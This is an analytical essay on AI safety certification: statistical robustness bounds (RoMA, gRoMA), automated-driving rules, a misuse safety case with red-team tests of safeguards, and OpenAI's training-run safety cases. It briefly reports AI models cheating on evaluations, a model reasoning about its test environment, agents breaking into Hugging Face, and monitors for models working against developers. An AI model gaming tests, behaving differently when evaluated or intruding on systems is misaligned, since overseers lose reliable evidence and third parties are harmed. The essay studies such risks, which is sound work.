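METR's results for Sol depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. A braking system that fails to recognise a pedestrian is easier to score, because everyone agrees that this is a failure. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) use automated emergency braking to illustrate a statistical certificate for AI systems. They argue that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe, but set no numerical limit on the risk and give no method for checking that a system meets one.

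### Setting the limit and testing against it

In the first of the proposal's two stages, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and defines the input variations the system must handle, such as glare or a scratched lens. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in return for mobility. They want the authority to decide in public and record its reasons, because engineers cannot derive an acceptable rate from a system's behaviour.

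In the second stage, the developer uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the limit, so the allowance for uncertainty favours the public. A formula determines the size of that allowance. The tools need only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outside laboratory could repeat the test without seeing the design. After a material update, the developer must retest the system against the same limit.

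The certificate covers accidental failures, not deliberate attacks, and applies only within the range of conditions the authority defined. Levy and Perl suggest that software in the car could detect conditions outside that range, such as extreme weather, and switch to a manoeuvre that minimises risk.

### RoMA and the altered images

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) introduced a tool for neural networks that classify images. Such a network gives each possible label a confidence score and chooses the label with the highest score. The tool estimates how often small random changes to an image would make the network choose a wrong label with high confidence.

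The method starts with one image that the network classifies correctly and makes, say, 1,000 copies, each with random changes up to a set size. It runs the copies through the network and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label for each copy. A copy counts as a failure if that confidence is above a threshold, which Levy and Katz set at 60%.

When failures are rare, 1,000 copies may contain none, so RoMA estimates the rate from the shape of the distribution. It first applies the Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether the scores fit a normal curve and gives extra weight to the extremes. If the scores fit, the share of the curve above the threshold is the estimated failure rate. In one example, the scores of 10,000 copies averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a failure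 rate of about 4%.

Fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images had scores that passed the normality test at the first attempt. When scores fail, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which raises every score to a power chosen to make the distribution closer to normal, and tests again. If the scores still fail, it gives no estimate. Levy and Katz got a result for 82% of their queries in one experiment and about 90% in another. An average over those results could mislead a regulator if the network does worst on the images that RoMA leaves out.

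The choice of confidence threshold also has a large effect. According to the fitted curve, the network gave a wrong label more than 50% confidence, which always makes that label its answer, in about 49% of the copies in the example. Raising the threshold from 60% to 70% would lower the estimated failure rate from about 4% to about 0.03%. Levy and Katz disregard mistakes below the threshold because a safety-critical system should warn its operator when it is unsure, but emergency braking leaves little time for a warning. Levy and Perl do not list this threshold among the authority's choices, and they use the same symbol, δ, for the threshold and the acceptable failure rate. A developer free to choose the threshold could change the estimated failure rate by a factor of more than 100 without changing the system.

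### gRoMA and the average over many images

A certificate has to cover more than one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA to a whole category, such as "pedestrian". It draws random images from the category, runs RoMA on those the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the sampling error. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from the true mean by t or more in a given direction is at most e^(−2nt²), whatever the distribution.

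The gRoMA experiment used 100 images per category and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, for which the formula gives e^(−0.5), or about 61%, too high to be a useful guarantee. The reported figure was below 0.16% for the worst category because the researchers assumed that the scores lay within five standard deviations of the average, a much narrower range than 0 to 100%. They justified this range by treating the scores as normally distributed. But a robustness score, the estimated share of altered copies that do not fail, cannot be above 100%, and most scores are close to it. In Levy and Katz's earlier results for aeroplanes, the average was 99.1% and the standard deviation 5.2 points, so a normal curve would put over 40% of the scores above 100%. A few fragile images could score far below the assumed range, and a sample of 100 might include none of them.

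gRoMA also leaves out images that the network gets wrong before anyone alters them. The network in the experiment misclassified about 6% of its test images, yet every category had a robustness score above 99.5%. For a car, this would mean ignoring any pedestrian that the system misses in clear conditions, so an authority would need a separate limit for those errors.

### Comparison with exact counts

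*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checked RoMA against an algorithm that divides up the whole range of inputs and calculates the exact failure rate. The algorithm finished within 24 hours for six small artificial networks, and RoMA's estimates were within 1 percentage point of the exact rate for all six. RoMA understated the failure rate in the two cases with the largest errors, including one where it estimated 9.6% and the exact rate was 10.6%.

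The exact algorithm ran out of time on all five aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA's estimates for them were. Levy and Perl's account wrongly suggests that this comparison covered them.

The researchers also tested two language models that sort sentences into positive and negative. They simulated typing errors by replacing single letters, with few enough possible replacements to try them all. RoMA's estimates from a sample of 500 sentences differed from the exact results by 0.17 and 0.10 percentage points, even though the scores had failed the normality test. This is encouraging, but the models misclassified more than 5% of the altered sentences. When errors are that common, simply counting them in the sample also works well, so the result is weak evidence that RoMA can estimate failures too rare to count.

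When scores fail the normality test, Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range of inputs until the scores pass. For language models, a developer might replace words with similar words instead of simulating typing errors. But the better of the two models had a robustness score of 97.2% with word replacements and 94.6% with typing errors, so the developer would be switching to an easier test even though users would still make typing errors.

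### A limit of one failure in a billion hours

In the braking example, the acceptable failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which Levy and Perl take from aviation's requirement for its most critical functions. They divide this rate among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. Suppose glare affects 5% of driving, lens damage 1%, and sensor noise 100%. The authority could then allow 4 failures per billion hours for glare, 30 for lens damage and 0.5 for noise, because 0.05 × 4 + 0.01 × 30 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.

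The example describes a procedure and contains no test results. Levy and Perl did not certify a deployed system, and they say that a full validation would require one. They point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the answer for this limit. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, e^(−2nt²) must equal 0.01, so

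n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

Each of these has to be a separate image of a pedestrian, since further altered copies of the same image do not count. A computer that processed 1,000 images a second would need about 73 million years. Even then, the margin would equal the whole limit, so the system could pass only if its estimated failure rate was zero. Assuming a narrower range of scores, as gRoMA does, reduces the number of images needed. But for a million images to be enough, a developer would have to know beforehand that no two images differed in failure rate by more than about 7 in 10 million.

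A test that allows no failures needs far fewer trials. At 99% confidence the 3/n rule becomes 4.6/n, so the developer needs about 4.6 × 10⁹ trials. Reactor analysts can stop at 59 runs because they only have to cover 95% of outcomes. The same computer could run 4.6 billion trials in under two months, but finding that many independent street scenes would be much harder. The developer could reach that number by altering 1,000 photographs millions of times each, but the results would reveal little about streets outside those photographs.

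RoMA avoids such numbers by extrapolating. On a normal curve, one failure in a billion corresponds to a score about six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 scores is usually a little over three. The estimate therefore depends on the curve keeping its shape where there are no observations. If one altered copy in 100,000 triggered a separate fault in the network, a sample of 1,000 copies would miss the fault about 99% of the time. The scores could then pass the normality test and give an estimate below 10⁻⁹, although the true failure rate would be at least 10,000 times that. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that an unsafe system could be certified as a result.

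If the scores were normally distributed, an allowance could cover the sampling error, because with 1,000 copies the true failure rate would probably be no more than about four times the estimate. However, the validation results can't show that the scores are normal that far into the tail. An error of 0.17 percentage points is negligible when the failure rate is 5%, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of 10⁻⁹.

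The units do not match either, because the limit is a rate per hour and RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If each were an independent chance of a dangerous failure, the limit per image would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴. In practice, successive images are very similar, a system that misses a pedestrian in one may brake on the next, and most hours of driving include no emergency. A developer would need data on how often emergencies happen and how long errors last to convert the probability per image into a rate per hour. Weighting by share of driving time does not help, because the result is still a probability per image.

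### Earlier work on very rare failures

Experts in software reliability met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate rigorously that it met its numerical requirements, which were often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that they wrote the earlier paper because some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours.

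Testing on the road instead of on images would measure failures per hour, but it would require an impractical amount of driving. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence, a developer would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars about 525 years of driving day and night. The developer would have updated the software many times by then, and each material change would call for new evidence.

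Aviation uses the 10⁻⁹ figure without testing software for billions of hours. According to Levy and Perl, aviation's software standard requires a development process that lets engineers trace requirements through the finished program, and certification relies on source code review and other structural checks. Levy and Perl consider such checks unsuitable for neural networks, whose behaviour is spread across huge numbers of learned values. They therefore keep aviation's limit but must replace most of the supporting evidence with sampling, which is weakest for very rare failures.

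### Where the certificate could work

Sampling is much more practical at modest failure rates. To show at 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a developer needs 4,603 independent trials without a failure. The developer doesn't need to assume a normal distribution. A camera that inspects parts on one production line under constant lighting would suit such a certificate, because the developer could collect all the images where the system will work.

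RoMA may also be useful for comparing categories. Levy and Katz found that altered images of cats caused confident errors more than four times as often as altered images of trucks. They suggest that engineers could require different scores for different categories, such as a higher one for stop signs than for parking signs, to focus effort where mistakes are most dangerous.

The separation of the two stages does not depend on RoMA. Under the European Code, a company writes its own acceptance criterion and also measures its model against it. Levy and Perl would make an authority decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone sees a test result, which makes it harder to adjust the limit to suit a product. But the authority also has to consider what a test can show. If it sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a system that it can only sample, applicants will have to rely partly on assumptions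 to show that they meet it. An emergency brake backs up a human driver, so there is also a case for a less demanding limit.

### How regulators approve automated driving

Regulators of driverless cars have taken a different approach. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Emergency braking, unlike these systems, only assists a driver, but in both cases the worst failures should be too rare to be counted in a test.

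The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft global regulation on automated driving systems took roughly ten years to finalise and relies on a safety case instead of a single performance metric. The draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

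Under the proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and report on safety after release. They also need a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life and can be audited. UN News (2026) adds that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. Levy and Perl's proposal would need similar criteria, because a developer who simulates glare has to show that the simulated glare resembles real glare.

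According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The allowance for uncertainty therefore rests mostly on argument. This lets a manufacturer combine several kinds of evidence, none of which could establish a very low failure rate alone, but two authorities could examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a system matches a careful driver. The FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they were a beginning and not the "definitive validation of this technology".

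*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the independent bodies that must assess AI safety components in European industrial machinery have no concrete, systematic method that they accept, although they have methods for conventional software. Locherer and colleagues also favour a structured argument, but they would attach measurements to its claims and keep checking them after release. For example, if a detector missed a person in more than five frames in a row, the developer would have to investigate and might have to update the system. A run of missed frames is closer to a real hazard than an error on a single altered image, and it happens often enough to count. But the developer can count such runs only if another sensor or a human reviewer establishes that someone was there.

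## A safety case for safeguards against misuse

AI developers, like the makers of driverless cars, have begun to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used them. The developer chooses the test and the allowance and argues for both. A reviewer then looks for faults in the argument.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. A developer might claim that a model cannot help with some attack and offer test results as evidence. The argument has to explain why those results support the claim. A reviewer can agree that the model failed every test and still reject the case because the tests do not resemble a real attack.

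Older safety cases dealt with systems that engineers built to a specification, and their arguments largely held until the next design change. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training it, and that a supplier may update a model without the consent of the company that uses it.

### What the developer claims

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote a safety case for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Several of them work at AISI and one works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the assistant lacks the ability and must argue instead that the safeguards keep the risk low.

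The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a threshold, T. The developer can express T in deaths or financial damage per year, and derives it from the risk levels in its own safety framework. The developer therefore writes its own acceptance criterion, as under the European Code.

Three claims support the top-level claim: the assistant can exceed the threshold only by helping novices along one route to harm, the safeguards and a response plan keep that risk below T, and the developer will keep the safeguards in place. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. The case covers skilled, well-funded groups only through the first claim, whose evidence is expert assessment of capability tests.

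### Measuring the effort to get past the safeguards

The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report weaknesses. To measure how well these safeguards work, it hires a red team, people who try to get past them. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. The developer records how long each red team member takes to get useful answers, and scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the assistant would have given without safeguards.

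Banning red team members would slow the team down and make its results erratic, so the developer instead tells members when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. A separate test measures how long a ban would delay a real user.

Much of the allowance for error lies in how the developer sets up this test. The red team should be more skilled than novices and have at least the same resources. Its members may take the requests in any order, although a novice would need the answers in a particular order. They earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. These choices tend to overstate the risk, like the pessimistic assumptions in the reactor cooling rule, but the developer has to defend each of them.

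The developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours in normal use, but in the test it also updates them whenever a red team member has obtained three answers. The red team therefore faces safeguards that adapt faster than the real ones. Clymer and colleagues call this conservative because, in their example, experts judge that a novice cannot benefit from more than three answers a day. The choice is safe only if the experts are right, because the test would overstate the protection if a novice could use ten answers a day.

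### From effort to expected harm

The developer then has to find out whether the extra effort would stop enough people. Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift.

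The safeguards change p(t). Suppose a novice with the unprotected assistant makes Q requests per day, so that r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and may give up first.

In an invented example, novices make 10 attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Half of the novices give up after two months and the other half after four. With the unprotected assistant, the chance of success is 1% after one month, 4% after two and 10% after four, and rises steadily in between.

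| | Success after 2 months | Success after 4 months | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | $50 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 4% | 10% | $700 million |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 1% | 4% | $250 million |
| Safeguards add half to the time needed | 2% | 6% | $400 million |

With a threshold of $250 million, the assistant passes if the safeguards double the time needed, because the uplift is then $200 million. If they increase the time by only half, the uplift is $350 million and the assistant fails. The red team's results can therefore decide the outcome. The number of attempts can too, but no red team can measure it, and 20 attempts a year instead of 10 would raise the uplift from $200 million to $400 million.

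The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues think a developer can make all of them conservative, although they acknowledge that some are false. For example, the model treats attempts as independent, but one novice's success might teach others how to succeed.

### Responding after release

Far more people can look for weaknesses once the assistant is public, so the developer promises to keep testing. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

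To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. The risk rose gradually because novices still needed time to finish their attempts, and it crossed the threshold after three months. The developer therefore has a safety margin of about two months if it notices the failure at once, but no margin if it takes ten weeks to notice, because a further month would take it past the threshold.

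Both figures are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, and the three months depend on example values for the model's inputs. The simulation also assumes that the failure does not change how often people make attempts, but news of it might prompt more. Where someone could cause great harm within days, a one-month response time would be useless. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

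### The weakest evidence

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right when the model is used to find out which inputs matter, but it is a weaker reason to rely on the final figure.

A developer can choose conservative estimates, but too many of them can make a safe assistant fail the assessment. For example, if the developer doubles its best estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success, the estimated risk is eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues want reliable evaluations that need less conservatism, but nobody has yet developed them.

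Expert assessment is also the only support the case offers for the choice of requests, the inputs and assumptions of the uplift model, and the assumptions of the simulation. The claim that the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use relies partly on a judgement that language models cannot yet fake good behaviour well enough to pass safety testing. METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, which is a reason to ask for newer evidence.

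### How doubt limits a claim

A reviewer who finds no fault in an argument may still doubt it. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out how such doubt affects a numerical claim. They considered an assessor who is confident, but not certain, that a system's failure rate is no higher than a stated value.

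Let p be that rate and let 1 − x be the assessor's confidence in it. If the claim is true, the worst case is a failure rate of exactly p. If it is false, the assessor has said nothing about how bad the system might be, so the worst case is that it always fails. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

chance of failure ≤ (1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + (1 − x)p.

With p = 0.0001 and x = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%. An assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands may therefore have to allow for one failure in 100. Even if a better test result lowered p to one in a million, the bound would still be just over 1%, because nearly all of it comes from x.

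Engineers sometimes reason less strictly. Bishop and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 and so treats it as certain that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But 99% confidence only bounds the chance of failure at about 1 in 100, which is ten times higher. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes just over 99.9% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

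Assuming that the system always fails is extreme, and experience soon rules it out. After 100 real demands without a failure, the same worst-case reasoning lowers the bound in the first example from 1% to about 0.014%. Strigini (2023) notes more generally that long safe operation brings the conservative estimate down towards the original claim. But the demands must represent real use, someone must notice every failure, and the system must stay the same. AI developers may never see most serious misuse attempts, and they often replace their models.

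The bound is less severe for misuse, because an assistant with useless safeguards does not cause disaster every time. In the invented example, suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the uplift is at most $200 million, and thinks it is otherwise at most $650 million, the figure for the unprotected assistant. The expected uplift is then at most 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 650, or about $223 million, which is still below the threshold. If the unprotected uplift were $20 billion, the same 5% doubt would add $1 billion. The more a developer relies on its safeguards, the surer the reviewer has to be that they work. To credit them with a hundredfold reduction in risk, the reviewer has to have less than 1% doubt.

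### Confidence in a long argument

Such confidence is hard to reach when an argument has many parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case for the claim that a model could not help with cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in all seven, a reviewer needed 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952). With 95% confidence in each, the reviewer would be only about 70% confident in all seven.

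Meeting the risk threshold of 1 in 100,000 in *Affirmative safety* would require doubt about the whole argument to be even smaller than that. If seven components shared that doubt equally, each would need to have less than about a 1.4 in a million chance of being wrong. Nobody can make a credible judgement that precise about whether a set of requests is representative.

Barrett and colleagues also asked language models to play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. Others can repeat this procedure, unlike a private judgement by the developer's staff, but the estimates can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found it very difficult to obtain credible numbers at all, but they still recommend trying because the attempt exposes weak points in a case. They knew of no standard guidance on how AI developers should assess confidence.

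The record of past safety cases would be one source of such numbers. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) says that expensive analyses in support of very low accident rates are "so often wrong". Strigini has suggested studying history to learn how much to doubt each kind of claim. AI has too short a record for that, and its safety cases may not resemble those for aircraft.

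### A second line of evidence

A developer can reduce doubt about a claim by supporting it with two different lines of evidence. If each has a 5% chance of being misleading, and the two are independent, the chance that both mislead is 0.25%. But two lines of evidence often share an assumption. If a shared assumption accounts for 2 of those 5 percentage points, the chance that both mislead is about 2.1%, and improving the rest of either line can't bring it below 2%.

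If two red teams use the same list of requests, and the list omits what a novice would ask, both results will be misleading. A better second line of evidence would use different experts, requests and methods.

Littlewood and Wright studied how two lines of evidence combine in 2007, using a probabilistic model of an idealised safety system. In one plausible example, adding a second line of evidence cut the doubt to a third of its earlier level. They also found that a second line could lower an assessor's confidence even when all its results were favourable. This can happen when unusually clean results make the assessor suspect the test. For example, a red team may fail to get past the safeguards because they are strong or because the red team is weak.

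A British defence standard recommended two diverse lines of evidence in 1996, but Bishop and colleagues note that it gave no guidance on how much confidence the second would add.

### Limits on what anyone may claim

Regulators can also refuse to accept very strong claims. British nuclear regulators have long been reluctant to accept that a single software-based protection system will fail less than about once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. This limit is a fixed allowance in a regulatory process that otherwise depends on argument.

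Britain licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s with a software-based system to shut it down safely. The original requirement was that the system fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but according to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. Engineers then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the less demanding requirement based on the quality of the software's development and extensive analysis of its code. Statistical tests supported it only after they had licensed the reactor.

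The lower claim was easier to support, but Bishop and colleagues observe that nobody stated how confident the regulators were in it or how confident they needed to be. British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and a study group later discussed a formal principle that would also require assessors to be as confident as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted the idea by 2011.

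A lower limit helps only if something else can provide the rest of the required safety. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, takes a similar approach to AI in nuclear plants. Adelard says that testing is limited because AI systems are opaque and often lack a specification of what they should do. It advises assessing the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component, and looks for uses where the plant can tolerate the AI's unreliability. It thinks a safety case is usually infeasible for AI that keeps learning during operation.

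An AI assistant on the open internet has no hardware shutdown system to back it up. Clymer and colleagues mention making society harder to harm as one substitute, such as by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In their model, this lowers either the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds or the damage if it does, so the safety case can rely on weaker claims about the developer's own safeguards. But the developer doesn't control these measures and can't promise that they will stay in place.

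### Nimrod and confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had missed the danger. The Nimrod Review of 2009, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found the case full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record was safe anyway, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand.

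Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised the safety case method because of confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Supporters of safety cases have tried to build that attitude into the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks a case's writers to record "defeaters", specific reasons a step in the argument might fail, and to deal with each one. The writers must also justify their belief that they have found all the relevant doubts. This is the hardest part, because a team that has overlooked a danger will not know its list is incomplete. Barrett and colleagues therefore want outsiders whose explicit aim is to find flaws in the case. British nuclear principles already call for people independent of the supplier to check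 finished safety software and how it was made.

The misuse case partly answers Leveson's criticism because the red team is paid to defeat the safeguards. But nobody earns a bonus for finding a fault in the uplift model, where an error in the number of attempts can matter as much as a weakness in the safeguards.

Outsiders can't help much if they don't understand the case. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that people may come to use safety cases more to produce documents than to reach sound judgements, and that AI tools could make this worse by generating text that looks coherent. He proposes that people who make safety decisions write down what they personally understand about the system and its risks, so that others can challenge them. This approach would have suited the Nimrod case, although an expert who is confident but mistaken could also write a convincing statement.

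### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

The misuse case concerns the release of a finished product, but a model can also cause harm during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

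Some of the guidelines are specific enough for a reviewer to check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set the levels of recognition that block further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines do not cover the internal use or release of models.

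Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the case, and it would count in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but also to want it approved. The veto protects against one overconfident manager, but less well against an assumption that everyone in the company shares.

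By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said that a model needed a safety review before each new stage of development and release. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, whose first assessments will complement its safety cases.

Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors could detect models reasoning about doing so. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish its conclusions, along with any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but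 argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.
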